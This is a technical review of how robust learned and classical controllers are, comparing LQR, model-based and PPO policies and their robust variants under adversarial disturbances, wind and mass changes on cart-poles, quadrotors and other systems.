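Gradient ascent finds a local maximum of the cost, so the disturbance it returns may not be the worst one. Because its horizon is 40 steps, the adversary would also miss a disturbance that lowers the cart-pole's cost for two seconds and destabilizes the control loop in the third.

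When theory gives the true worst case, a search for damaging disturbances can be checked against it. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) does this for a one-variable system with an unknown parameter, where the largest possible peak is $1+\Delta$ and $\Delta$ measures the uncertainty. The attacks included random restarts and an adversary that delays its choice of parameter. None exceeded the limit for any $\Delta$ between 0.25 and 500, and the disturbance from the proof reached it. Donti and colleagues report no such comparison, but their benchmark could have included a partial one. For a given linear gain, the matrix inequality gives a disturbance size below which no adversary can cause divergence, and they could have measured how far above that size the gradient search first causes it.

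Later work on certified controllers gives gradient search a smaller role. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it to find states and disturbances where a stability condition comes closest to failing, and trains on them. But the guarantee depends on verifying the condition over a whole region.

The search might also be weaker against PPO than against MBP. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), gradient attacks on image classifiers progressed more slowly when the classifier was trained with reinforcement learning instead of ordinary supervised learning. During an attack, the gradients of the reinforcement-trained classifiers were smaller (about 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the supervised ones) and less steady in direction. This result may not carry over to controllers, but if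 PPO policies have similar gradients, a fixed number of ascent steps would understate their worst case. A milder result for PPO than for MBP would then not prove that PPO is more robust.

Short runs can hide instability even without an adversary. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) trained cart-pole policies with PPO and found that many that earned a perfect reward over the training horizon became unstable in longer simulations.

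Run length also affects whether a controller is labelled "unstable", because the benchmark assigns that label by comparing the controller's cost with those of the other methods. A deviation that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold in the cart-pole's ten seconds but sixteenfold in the quadrotor's four. The benchmark could therefore label a controller unstable on the cart-pole but report a high, finite cost for one that diverges at the same rate on the quadrotor.

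## The 2020 benchmark experiment: what stayed stable and what diverged

Under adversarial disturbances, plain LQR diverged on both the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. MBP diverged on the cart-pole, and its cost rose more than 200-fold on the quadrotor. PPO's cost rose 24-fold on the cart-pole and 18-fold on the quadrotor, but neither result was classed as unstable. Robust LQR's cost rose four- to fivefold on both.

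The table gives the average costs that Donti and colleagues measured over 50 runs, both under attack and on the original dynamics, which include mild random disturbances.

| Controller | Cart-pole, original dynamics | Cart-pole, attacked | Quadrotor, original dynamics | Quadrotor, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 36.3 | unstable | 5.4 | unstable |
| MBP | 3.6 | unstable | 2.5 | 545.7 |
| PPO | 7.2 | 172.1 | 7.7 | 137.6 |
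| Robust LQR | 10.2 | 42.2 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Robust MPC | 10.2 | 47.8 | 13.8 | unstable (numerical) |
| RARL | 8.3 | 41.2 | 12.2 | 63.1 |
| Robust MBP | 9.7 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 25.7 |
| Robust PPO | 8.4 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 26.5 |

MBP had the lowest cost of all eight controllers on the original dynamics of both machines, so it is the clearest example of a controller that does well on average but badly in the worst case.

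It is doubtful that MBP stayed stable on the quadrotor. Because the cost is quadratic, a 218-fold increase means that deviations and commands were about 15 times as large (in root-mean-square terms, using the cost's own weights). The factor is about 4 for PPO and about 2 for robust LQR. MBP's 15-fold increase probably carried the drone outside the region where the bound describes the actual linearisation error. MBP's attacked cost was also 21 times the lowest attacked cost on the quadrotor, which would count as unstable under a slightly stricter reading of the benchmark's criterion.

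### Sample trajectories and training curves

Donti and colleagues plot one cart-pole run under adversarial disturbances for each of six controllers. The LQR and MBP runs diverge. The PPO run neither diverges nor clearly settles within ten seconds. The robust LQR, robust MBP and robust PPO runs all converge. They don't plot such runs for RARL or robust MPC, or for any controller on the quadrotor.

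One trajectory is weak evidence about the other 49. PPO's average cost of 172.1 could come from 50 runs with costs near that value, or from 49 runs with a cost of 42, matching robust LQR, and one with a cost of about 6,500. In the second case, PPO would have failed from one starting state in 50. The average does not distinguish these cases, and the benchmark does not include the number of runs that diverged.

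Donti and colleagues also tested the networks during training, every 10 updates for MBP and every 18 for PPO. Costs on the original dynamics settled quickly. Under worst-case disturbances, the non-robust versions of both became unstable very early in training, while the robust versions never did. Training probably removed the tolerance to disturbances that the non-robust policies had at first because they started from a robust LQR gain.

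In the one-variable system $\dot x = x+u+w$ with $|w|\le 2.5|x|$, a policy whose gain moves from the robust LQR value to the standard LQR value has achieved 86% of the possible reduction in nominal cost by the time it can no longer tolerate the worst-case disturbance. An engineer who knew this limit could stop there. In the benchmark, however, stability was lost so early that stopping training a little sooner would probably not have helped.

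The early instability is hard to reconcile with the results for PPO on the cart-pole and both networks on the quadrotor, whose costs under attack were finite. Either these policies regained some tolerance later in training, or the description of early instability fits most training curves but not all.

### Why PPO lost less than MBP on the two machines

On both machines, PPO did worse than MBP on the original dynamics but better under attack, most likely because training moved it less far from its robust starting point. On the quadrotor, PPO's cost was 7.7, higher than LQR's 5.4. A policy that has reduced its average cost less has probably also lost less of its tolerance to disturbances, although the benchmark does not directly measure how far either policy moved.

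The adversary's gradient search could also have been weaker against PPO, as the image-classifier experiments suggest. A gradient-free attack would help separate the two explanations, but Donti and colleagues report none.

The explanation that exploration noise prepares PPO for disturbances is less convincing, because independent noise of fixed strength does not change LQR's optimal gain.

Whatever the reason for PPO's milder results, they did not extend to the benchmark's other systems with state-dependent disturbances, where it diverged every time.

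### Synthetic systems and the microgrid

The benchmark's other three NLDIs are the two synthetic systems and the microgrid, whose state consists of voltage deviation, frequency deviation and a diesel generator's power output.

A fourth system is a polytopic linear differential inclusion (PLDI):

$$\dot x = A(t)x+B(t)u ,$$

where the pair $(A(t),B(t))$ can be any weighted average of three fixed pairs, and the weights can change at every moment. Relative to any single pair, the difference is proportional to the state and the command. It is therefore another state-dependent disturbance.

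In the fifth system, which Donti and colleagues label $H_\infty$, the size limit on the disturbance does not depend on the state. The table lists the cost on the original dynamics first and the cost under attack second.

| Controller | NLDI, $D=0$ | NLDI, $D\neq0$ | Microgrid | PLDI | $H_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 373 / unstable | 278 / unstable | 4.59 / unstable | 96.3 / unstable | 181 / 219 |
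| MBP | 16 / unstable | 15 / unstable | 0.60 / unstable | 3.3 / unstable | 88 / 112 |
| PPO | 21 / unstable | 82 / unstable | 0.61 / unstable | 8.0 / unstable | 114 / 143 |
| Robust LQR | 253 / 1009 | 199 / 1900 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 19.2 / 43.3 | 165 / 206 |
| Robust MPC | 253 / 873 | 199 / 1667 | 0.73 / 0.92 | 19.2 / 44.1 | – |
| RARL | 27 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 15.8 / unstable | 115 / 145 |
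| Robust MBP | 69 / 1111 | 69 / 1855 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 18.6 / 21.9 | 116 / 147 |
| Robust PPO | 33 / 2321 | 80 / 1669 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 10.2 / 16.1 | 125 / 158 |

LQR, MBP and PPO each diverged on all four systems with state-dependent disturbances. Including the two machines, the controllers diverged in 15 of 18 tests.

The disturbances on the synthetic NLDIs were probably very large. The experimenters drew the entries of $A$, $C$ and $G$ from normal distributions. If these had unit variance, a full-sized disturbance in the system with $D=0$ typically pushes the state at a rate of about $3.2\|x\|$, compared with $2.2\|x\|$ for the plant's own dynamics. An adversary that picks the direction can do more damage than this. Few engineers would expect a controller designed with $w=0$ to keep the system stable under a disturbance this large, so these results show little about how LQR, MBP and PPO respond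 to modest modelling errors.

The PLDI is similarly harsh because its three pairs of matrices are drawn independently at random, so the controller has to handle any mixture of three unrelated plants.

Of the four systems, the microgrid is the most informative about plain LQR because its cost weights are not random. $Q$ and $R$ are diagonal, with a weight of 1 on voltage and frequency and 0.1 on everything else. The classical gain and phase margins therefore apply at the plant input, with a small loss from the 0.01-second time steps. LQR still diverged, which is possible because the disturbance need not resemble an error in the command. The random weights on the other systems therefore do not fully explain LQR's failures.

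The microgrid's disturbance bound is less realistic. Here $w$ is the gap between customers' power demand and solar output. The bound $|w|\le\|Cx\|$, with a random $C$, forces this gap to be zero whenever voltage, frequency and diesel power are on target, and allows a larger gap when they deviate. But passing clouds reduce solar output regardless of voltage.

### When the disturbance cannot grow with the state

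On the $H_\infty$ system, no controller diverged, and non-robust MBP had the lowest cost under attack (112). Non-robust PPO, at 143, also did slightly better than robust MBP and robust PPO. In their summary of these results, Donti and colleagues write that the non-robust methods "either went unstable or received much larger losses", which is accurate for the PLDI system but not for the $H_\infty$ system.

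The difference comes from the limit on the disturbance. Its size at time $t$ is at most $20f(2t/T)$, where $f$ is the standard normal density and $T$ is two seconds. This limit falls from 8.0 at the start of a run to 1.1 at the end, and the total energy is at most about 56. Because the limit does not depend on the state, the disturbance cannot act as a second feedback loop, and a stable linear loop stays bounded.

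Without a disturbance, LQR's loop is stable if the command can influence every unstable mode and the cost penalises each of them. Lee and colleagues state that, under these standard conditions in discrete time, minimising either the nominal or the adversarial cost gives a stabilising controller. This theorem does not cover MBP and PPO. They stayed bounded in the experiment, but a two-second run is only limited evidence that they remain bounded.

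Every controller's cost rose by between 21% and 27%, and the controllers ranked in the same order under attack as on the original dynamics. However, the attack may have been weak. The original dynamics already included a disturbance from a randomly initialised network, whose output the experimenters scaled to fit the same limit. If that disturbance was already near full size, an attack could do little more than change its direction. Donti and colleagues explain their attack method only for the NLDIs, so it is also unclear how thorough the search for attacks was on this system.

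### Plain LQR did poorly even without an attack

Donti and colleagues write that non-robust methods often do better than robust ones on the original dynamics. This holds for MBP on all seven systems. PPO beat robust PPO on five, tied on the microgrid and was slightly worse on the NLDI with $D\neq0$ (82 against 80). But plain LQR beat robust LQR only on the quadrotor. Its cost was 10% higher than robust LQR's on the $H_\infty$ system, 40–47% higher on the two NLDIs, and 3.6 to 6.3 times as high on the cart-pole, the PLDI and the microgrid.

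This looks paradoxical, because LQR minimises the cost that the benchmark measured. No controller can achieve a lower cost on a linear system with no disturbance and an infinite horizon. The original dynamics differ from these conditions in several ways, and the disturbance is probably the most important difference.

In the one-variable system with cost weights of 3 on the state and 1 on the command, a fairly mild disturbance reverses the order of LQR and robust LQR. Starting from $x=1$ with $w=0$, LQR (gain 3) has a cost of 3.0 and robust LQR (gain about 4.6) has a cost of 3.37. With $w=x$, which is 40% of the permitted size and was not chosen to hurt a particular controller, the costs are 6.0 and 4.65. The opposite disturbance, $w=-x$, favours LQR, but if each direction occurs in half of the runs, robust LQR still has the lower average cost (3.6 against 4.0). For a barely sufficient controller,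 a disturbance that weakens the loop raises the cost more than an equal disturbance in the opposite direction lowers it.

On the synthetic NLDIs, a randomly initialised neural network generated the disturbance in the original dynamics. If that network took the state as its input, the disturbance was a fixed extra feedback loop, present in both training and testing. MBP and PPO could then have learned to compensate for it, but LQR could not. This would explain why MBP's cost on the NLDI with $D=0$ was 16 while LQR's was 373. It would also mean that MBP and PPO did well there partly because they were tested on the same disturbance they were trained with.

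The cart-pole adds nonlinearity. Donti and colleagues chose its starting states so that plain LQR would not go unstable on the original dynamics, which suggests that LQR failed from larger tilts or displacements. LQR's high average cost of 36.3 may come from runs that began near the edge of its region of attraction. Donti and colleagues restricted the quadrotor's starting states in the same way, but LQR's cost there was low, so the linear model was probably more accurate for the states that occurred.

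The short runs may have mattered too, especially on the quadrotor, where MBP's cost was less than half of LQR's. LQR minimises cost over an infinite horizon, but runs lasted only four seconds on the quadrotor and two on most of the other systems. Stopping early can favour a controller that leaves deviations uncorrected. In the one-variable system $\dot x=x+u$, with a weight of 60 on the command instead of 1, LQR's cost over two seconds is 119. The cost of doing nothing is 80, even though the state grows more than sevenfold. The random cost matrices could well have penalised some commands this heavily relative to the deviations they correct, so a low cost over two seconds is weak evidence of stability even when nobody attacks the controller.

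So only the quadrotor result supports the claim that a good average-case LQR loses stability in the worst case. On the other systems where plain LQR diverged, robust LQR beat it in both tests, so there was no trade-off between average-case and worst-case performance.

### What the robust networks gained and gave up

Donti and colleagues claim on their poster that projecting a network's actions onto a set of stabilising actions improves average-case performance over robust baselines and keeps the system stable in the worst case. On all seven systems, robust MBP and robust PPO outperformed robust LQR under the original dynamics and remained stable under adversarial disturbances.

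The improvement over robust LQR varied widely. On the NLDI with $D=0$, robust PPO's cost was 87% lower (33 versus 253), but robust MBP's cost was only 5% lower on the cart-pole and 3% lower on the PLDI. Without repeated training runs, differences that small might not be real.

The claim also depends on counting only provably robust methods as baselines. RARL, which is not provably robust, had a lower cost than robust MBP on the original dynamics of four systems, including the cart-pole.

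The projection reduced MBP's performance much more than PPO's. On the original dynamics, robust MBP's loss was 2.7 times that of MBP on the cart-pole and 4.4 times on the quadrotor, while PPO's loss rose by only 17% and 8%. This is partly because the policy PPO found without the projection was already less efficient than MBP's. But robust PPO also beat robust MBP on four of the seven systems, even though MBP trains with full knowledge of the dynamics. Robust PPO had 20 times as many simulated runs, and a projection can block the gradients MBP depends on, since some changes to the network's output no longer change the command.

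Urieli argues that the projection restricts the allowable actions and makes neural policies less flexible on nonlinear systems. The increases in MBP's cost fit that criticism. But robust MBP's cost was also 4.3 and 4.6 times MBP's on the synthetic NLDIs, whose only possible nonlinearity was in the disturbance. The restriction therefore raises cost even when the rest of the dynamics are linear, and a nonlinear version of the method would not necessarily remove the increase.

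### Stable but expensive on the microgrid

In the microgrid experiment, provable stability did not ensure low cost under attack. On the original dynamics, the robust networks' cost was 16% lower than robust LQR's (0.61 against 0.73). Under attack, the cost was 7.68 for robust MBP and 8.91 for robust PPO, compared with 0.99 for robust LQR and 2.17 for RARL, which has no stability proof.

All three controllers with proofs satisfy the same condition, $\dot V\le-\alpha V$, but not necessarily by the same margin. In the one-variable example with $\alpha=0.1$, robust LQR gives a gain of about 4.7, well above the minimum of 3.55 that satisfies the condition. A projected network that minimises nominal cost would lower the gain to 3.55, because the nominal cost keeps falling until the gain reaches that limit.

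| Controller in the one-variable example | Gain | Cost with $w=0$ | Cost with $w=2.5x$ | Cost with $w=2.5x$, first two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LQR | 4.7 | 3.40 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| Projected network | 3.55 | 3.06 | 156 | 28 |

The network's cost is 10% lower than the other controller's when there is no disturbance and 15 times as high under attack, yet the proof applies equally to both. Something similar probably happened on the microgrid, where training used up any margin the stability condition left because the training cost did not include a reward for keeping it. This is an inference, because Donti and colleagues do not report which $\alpha$ they used or how close the networks came to the limit.

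The condition also does not limit control effort. When $D=0$, as on the microgrid, it rules out commands that are too weak in the stabilising direction but allows arbitrarily strong ones. Part of the cost under attack could therefore come from large commands rather than slow convergence.

On other systems, the robust networks did much better than robust LQR under attack. On the cart-pole, robust PPO had a cost of 16.3, compared with 42.2 for robust LQR. On the quadrotor, both robust networks had less than half the cost of robust LQR. The networks can outperform robust LQR under attack because robust LQR is designed to minimise an upper bound on nominal cost, not the attacked cost. In the one-variable example, a gain of 7.4 would reduce the cost under $w=2.5x$ from 10.4 to 7.4.

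The room for improvement that robust LQR left on the original dynamics did not reliably predict how well the networks did under attack. The networks did well on the cart-pole, the quadrotor and the PLDI, where there was a lot of room, and the microgrid, where there was little, also fit the pattern. But the NLDI with $D=0$ had the most room, and robust PPO's cost under attack there was more than twice robust LQR's. It was also 70 times robust PPO's own cost on the original dynamics, a larger relative increase than non-robust PPO suffered on either machine. A large increase in cost is therefore not proof of instability, and a designer who cares about worst-case cost has to include it in the training objective.

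### RARL and robust MPC

Donti and colleagues write that RARL, like the non-robust methods, goes unstable or incurs much larger losses than their own controllers. RARL did diverge on the synthetic NLDIs and the PLDI. On the cart-pole, however, its cost under attack was 41.2, lower than robust MBP's 50.0 and about the same as robust LQR's 42.2. On the quadrotor, its cost of 63.1 was close to robust LQR's 64.8 but more than double that of the two robust networks.

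RARL trains against a learned adversary, so it can prepare only for disturbances that this adversary finds. The size of the disturbance is a more plausible reason for RARL's failures on the synthetic NLDIs than the difficulty of searching many components, because $w$ has only two components there, compared with four on the cart-pole and six on the quadrotor. RARL also frequently went unstable during training, so its final results may depend on when training stopped.

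On the original dynamics, robust MPC had the same reported cost as robust LQR on all six systems where both ran. This suggests that robust MPC used its fallback, the robust LQR command, most of the time.

If the two controllers were nearly the same, comparing them also gives a rough check on the adversary. Excluding the quadrotor, where robust MPC failed for numerical reasons, their costs under attack differed by 2% to 14%, and neither was consistently better. Some of that difference could come from how good an attack the search found in each case. Gaps of this size between other controllers, such as RARL and robust LQR on the two machines, therefore do not establish which is more robust.

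Robust MPC was also far too slow to control these machines in real time on the benchmark laptop. Simulating 50 parallel quadrotor runs took 3,349 seconds with robust MPC and 0.88 seconds with robust LQR. Even if the solver handled the runs one after another, each command took about a third of a second, and the quadrotor needs a new one every 0.02 seconds.

The projected networks were much faster. Robust MBP took 1.15 seconds for the same 50 quadrotor runs, where $D=0$ and the projection has a simple formula. On the cart-pole, where $D\neq0$ and each command requires an iterative solver, it took 10.1 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per step for the whole batch, which is the length of a time step. Robust PPO also took longer to train on the cart-pole than ordinary PPO, at 690 minutes compared with 87.

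## Simulations with random disturbances and changed parameters

Exposing these failures in the 2020 benchmark required a gradient search with full access to each policy. Most simulation studies run less demanding tests that add random noise or wind, or change a physical parameter such as a drone's mass. Changing a parameter can reveal the same weakness if the tester picks the right one, but random noise and wind rarely reveal it. For example, the benchmark's own mild random disturbances did not reveal MBP's fragility.

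### Pole length and input noise

In *safe-control-gym*, Yuan and colleagues tested LQR, PPO and GP-MPC on the cart-pole. GP-MPC is a form of MPC that starts from an inaccurate model and learns the model's error from data. One test changed the length of the pole and the other added white noise to the force on the cart.

The ranking depended on the disturbance. With a changed pole length, LQR and GP-MPC lost less performance than PPO, although PPO improved if it had trained on poles of many lengths. RAP, a policy trained against an adversary that disturbed the force, performed well with noise on the force but less well with a changed pole length. It is unclear how LQR and GP-MPC compared with PPO under noise. Yuan and colleagues give the results only as plots. They write that LQR and GP-MPC are "no less resilient" than PPO, but also that GP-MPC may have suffered because it updates its command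 less often, which lets noise accumulate between updates.

They suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise to similar systems. The physics offers a more specific reason why LQR tolerated the wrong length. Near upright, their equations reduce to

$$\ddot\varphi \approx \frac{1}{c\,\ell}\left(g\varphi-\frac{u}{m_c+m_p}\right),$$

where $c$ depends only on the masses. The length $\ell$ divides both the pull of gravity and the effect of the command, and it drops out of the cart's acceleration altogether. A command that outweighs gravity for one length therefore outweighs it for every length, and only the speed of the pole's motion changes. With very high gains that can still matter, as in Soroka and Shaked's example. But it is a milder test than a disturbance that adds to gravity's pull without strengthening the command, which the 2020 benchmark allowed.

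### Noise compared with an unmodelled force

In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) compared MPC with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), on a cart-pole under three disturbances. MPC planned with a model that left out the disturbance. They tuned all three methods and trained five policies with each learning algorithm.

The first disturbance was random noise of up to 0.01 m/s on the cart's velocity at each step, and the second was smaller noise on all four state variables. The third was a force from friction and an uneven track, which depended only on the cart's position and velocity. The study also includes a score from 0 to 1 for how well the state and command predict the model's error.

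| Disturbance | How well state and command predict it | Cost of MPC | Cost of PPO | Cost of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity noise | not computed | 101.4 | 131.6 ± 34.1 | 103.5 ± 0.4 |
| Noise on all states | 0.00 | 88.0 | 251.3 ± 92.1 | 93.3 ± 2.7 |
| Track force | 0.98 | 104.2 | "diverged" | 96.3 ± 2.6 |

PPO's results are weak evidence that a disturbance tied to the state is more dangerous than noise. "Diverged" could mean that the pole fell or that training broke down. The track force was also much stronger than the noise. With the study's parameters, it reaches 2.9 newtons, against a maximum command of 10 newtons, and can change the cart's speed by 0.14 m/s in one step, 14 times as much as the velocity noise. Neither MPC nor SAC had any trouble with the track force.

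The direction of the force makes it less surprising that MPC and SAC coped. Friction opposes the cart's motion, and near the centre of the track the slope pushes almost equally hard at every position, so neither drives the cart away faster the further it strays. Schulte and colleagues also tested a planar quadrotor with ground effect, the extra lift a drone gets close to the floor. This force also depends on the state, but it pushes the drone up as it sinks. MPC's cost was 4.07 and PPO's was 4.59. The prediction score doesn't distinguish a force that pushes the machine back to its target from one that pushes it away.

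### Why random pushes rarely add up

To destabilise a loop, a disturbance has to keep pushing the state outward. The one-variable example makes this exact. Under LQR the closed loop is $\dot x=-2x+w$ with $|w|\le2.5|x|$. Multiplying by $x$ and averaging over many runs gives

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[x^2] = -2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]+\mathbb{E}[xw] .$$

The average squared deviation grows only while $\mathbb{E}[xw]$ exceeds $2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$. The bound limits $\mathbb{E}[xw]$ to at most $2.5\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, so growth continues only while the disturbance's outward push is more than 80% of its maximum.

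Noise whose sign is chosen without regard to the state cannot do this. It correlates with $x$ only because recent pushes still affect the state, and in this loop that effect decays with a time constant of half a second. If the noise has a fixed strength, $\mathbb{E}[xw]$ stays bounded while the restoring term grows with $x^2$, so the deviations level off at a finite size. If the noise grows with the state but its sign is random, the pushes largely cancel, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

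A random disturbance is less likely to point close to the harmful direction when it has more dimensions. The benchmark's adversary on the quadrotor chose a disturbance with six components. If a push needed at least 80% of its magnitude along the harmful direction, a random push in six dimensions would qualify about 1.5% of the time, and the next push would have to qualify too.

A wrong parameter differs from random noise because its effect is a fixed function of the state and the command. Suppose the error in the example is $w=ax$, with $a$ constant throughout a run. If a tester draws $a$ uniformly at random between −2.5 and 2.5, the loop diverges whenever $a$ is above 2, which happens in 10% of runs. At least one of a few dozen runs would almost certainly diverge, whereas noise of the same size would practically never cause divergence.

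Varying the pole's length tests only one parameter, which stays constant, and leaves all other state-dependent errors untested, including those that change from moment to moment.

### Quadrotors in turbulence

Wind is a natural test for a drone, and designers have worried that policies trained in simplistic wind will fail in realistic wind. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained PPO policies to hover at five levels of realism:

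- no wind
- single smooth gusts
- random turbulence with a standard spectrum
- the same turbulence with vortices and gust fronts added
- wind from a fluid simulation of the lower atmosphere.

Each level had five training runs, and Huang tested every policy in all five kinds of wind, with ten flights per policy. The main drone was a 0.83 kg racing model whose motors can lift four times its weight.

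The realism of the simulated wind made little difference. In winds of around 8 m/s, the typical position error was between 0.29 and 0.33 metres for every combination of training and test wind, and between 0 and 14% of flights crashed. Policies trained without wind crashed in 10% of flights in the most realistic wind and 6% of flights in still air, so wind probably caused only a minority of their crashes.

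In the three most realistic test winds, policies trained on simple gusts crashed in 2% of flights (one in 50), and those trained on vortices never crashed. One crash is too few to rank the two methods, so the published figures do not support Huang's conclusion that training on simple gusts gave the lowest crash rate in every kind of test wind. They do support the more cautious conclusion that computationally intensive wind simulations brought no measurable benefit on this drone.

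A geometric controller, a conventional design with fixed gains that computes errors directly from the drone's rotation matrix, never crashed. In the windy tests, its position error was about half that of the PPO policies. A second conventional controller, a PID controller, used gains from a drone weighing one thirtieth as much. It never crashed in still air but crashed in every windy flight. Random wind can therefore reveal bad tuning that doesn't show up under the nominal dynamics.

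The racing drone's good results are due more to the drone than to its controllers. An 8 m/s wind accelerates it by only about 0.5 m/s², a twentieth of gravity, and no PPO policy reached the thrust limit. Huang repeated the experiment on a 27-gram quadrotor, which the same wind accelerates by about 8 m/s². On this drone, the PPO policies crashed in 36 to 58% of flights and the geometric controller in 0 to 10%. Every controller failed in a 12 m/s wind, which is faster than the smaller drone can fly.

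All of this wind was nearly independent of the drone's errors. The turbulence varied over distances of about 10 metres, so a hovering drone that strays by 0.3 metres stays in almost the same air. Part of the drag does depend on the drone's own velocity, but that part damps the motion. Therefore, even in the fluid simulation, the air could not create a feedback loop that would destabilise the drone.

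PPO did better in a study that compared it with a weaker conventional controller. In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Al Tasim and Sun (2026) used PPO to learn a correction to the command of a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. A second network estimated the wind from the drone's motion and commands. In 225 level flights in winds of 4 to 12 m/s, the average error was 1.32 metres with the PD controller alone and 0.68 metres with the combination, which had the lower error every time. With the wind estimate switched off, the combination's average error was 0.99 metres. In winds of 13 to 15 m/s, stronger than any in training, the PD controller failed, while the combination's performance declined gradually.

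The learned correction can apply a torque of up to 5 newton-metres, enough to give this airframe an angular acceleration of about 60 radians per second squared, so a bad correction could overturn the drone despite the PD controller. The wind estimate creates a second feedback path because it depends on the drone's motion. Al Tasim and Sun's results are good evidence that this path helps in ordinary turbulence, but tests with random turbulence do not show whether a well-timed disturbance could exploit it.

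### Quadrotors with the wrong mass

A 5% change in mass reduced performance far more than turbulence reduced the racing drone's, although the experiments and controllers were different. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies a safety filter that changes a policy's command as little as possible to keep the machine within chosen limits, such as a minimum height. The paper reports the mass tests only for policies trained with SAC, so the failures below are not direct evidence about PPO.

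The table gives the share of episodes in which a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor broke one of those limits while trying to hold its position. Two of the methods discourage violations during training, one with a fixed penalty and the other with one that adjusts automatically.

| Policy, all trained with SAC | Nominal | Steady downward force, 3% of weight | 5% heavier | 5% lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
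| With safety filter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| No protection | 3% | 18% | 100% | 61% |
| Fixed penalty | 0% | 1% | 65% | 0% |
| Adjusting penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The policy with the adjusting penalty was safe in every episode under a 3% downward force but in none with 5% extra mass. In hover, extra mass acts mainly as a steady downward force, so the most downward force this policy can tolerate is probably between 3% and 5%.

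These violations do not necessarily mean that the drone is unstable. Like any constant push, extra weight shifts the resting point, so the drone may settle stably below the permitted minimum height.

Kushwaha and Biron blame the heavier drone's failures on its limited thrust, which can rise only 10% above the hover value, so the extra mass uses up half of the reserve. When they replaced the filter's learned model with the exact nominal equations, the heavier drone still broke a limit every time, so the learned model was not the cause. However, with a larger safety margin in the filter, only 0 to 16% of the heavier drone's episodes were unsafe, so the motors were usually strong enough.

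On an easier task, in which a planar quadrotor followed a path, 5% extra mass led to violations in 11% of episodes with the filter and 63% without protection. Depending on the task and the controller, the same small error can thus cause violations in few episodes or in all of them.

In the study's undisturbed cart-pole stabilisation tests, an unprotected PPO policy earned almost the same reward as LQR (137 against 136) but broke a limit in 28% of episodes, compared with 8% for LQR. Reward was therefore a poor guide to safety even with unchanged parameters.

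### Small margins that noise does not reveal

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, measured stability margins and ran disturbance tests on the same controllers. They compared PPO with a linear-quadratic controller with integral action, which also responds to accumulated error and so removes steady offsets. They also tested TD-MPC2, which, unlike MBP, learns its model from data and re-plans at every step.

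One of their systems consists of two masses joined by a spring. The controller pushes the first mass to position the second. The table lists the tracking error, which is the squared error summed over time, first without disturbances and then with measurement noise and an outside push.

| Controller | Tracking error, undisturbed | Tracking error, disturbed | Increase in loop gain that destabilises | Delay that destabilises |
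|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic with integral action | 6.04 | 6.5 | 11-fold | 0.17 s |
| PPO | 7.13 | 7.5 | 25% | 0.35 s |
| TD-MPC2 | 7.58 | 8.0 | 33% | 0.48 s |

The disturbances raised the linear controller's error by 8% and PPO's by 5%, so PPO was slightly more robust in this test. But strengthening PPO's commands by only 25% would destabilise its loop, while the linear controller tolerates an elevenfold increase. The test could not show this difference because the noise and the push did not change the loop gain. Gain margins are defined for linear systems, and for the two learned controllers they describe small movements at best. The delay margins rank PPO and the linear controller in the opposite order to the gain margins, so neither is more robust in every respect.

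Agyei and colleagues simulated the steering of an underwater vehicle with limits on the rudder's angle and speed, a rudder lag that the controllers' model left out, a constant disturbance and measurement noise, all at once. The linear controller had the largest gain margin on the undisturbed vehicle, but in this test its oscillations grew without bound, while PPO and TD-MPC2 overshot by 20 to 23% and then settled.

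They attribute this to windup. When the rudder reaches its limit, the accumulated error keeps growing, and the controller goes on steering hard long after it should have stopped. This controller lacked the correction that engineers routinely add to stop the accumulation at the limit, so they overstate the result when they call the failure a fundamental limitation of linear control. Plain LQR, as in the 2020 benchmark, doesn't accumulate error and so can't wind up. The result does show that a margin calculated without actuator limits does little to predict how a machine behaves when it reaches them.

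### What a low crash rate establishes

Kushwaha and Biron describe a way to use a count of failures to put an upper bound on a controller's failure rate. If a fixed controller has at most 8 unsafe episodes in 300 new ones, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all episodes under those conditions would be unsafe. The episodes must be independent, but the method doesn't require a model of the machine.

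The same reasoning gives a looser upper limit on the crash rate when the sample is smaller. Huang reports no crashes in 50 flights with the geometric controller in each kind of wind, which is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 5.8%. The PPO figures are more uncertain because each set of 50 flights comes from five policies, and a sixth training run could turn out differently.

Running more episodes makes the estimated failure rate more precise only for the conditions tested. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, the filtered SAC policies broke no protected limits in 500 nominal episodes, but when the drone was 5% heavier, they broke a limit in every one of 200 episodes.

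Mixing several conditions in one test helps, but it can hide a high failure rate under one of them. Kushwaha and Biron repeated their procedure with one of six conditions, including both changes in mass, drawn at random for each episode. After they adjusted the filter's margin, 19 of 20 quadrotor policies passed. Because each condition comes up in about one in six episodes, a policy could fail 30% of the time under one of them without its overall failure rate exceeding 5%. A designer therefore needs the failure rate for each condition separately.

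For gusts, a crash rate may be enough for an operator, since the wind does not respond to the drone's errors. But a swinging load responds to the drone's state and a slow motor responds to its commands, and random tests may have almost no chance of producing the combination that destabilises the loop. More runs of the same kind will not reveal it, though longer runs sometimes reveal a different weakness, as they did for some PPO policies on the cart-pole.

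## Simulations of policies trained against an adversary

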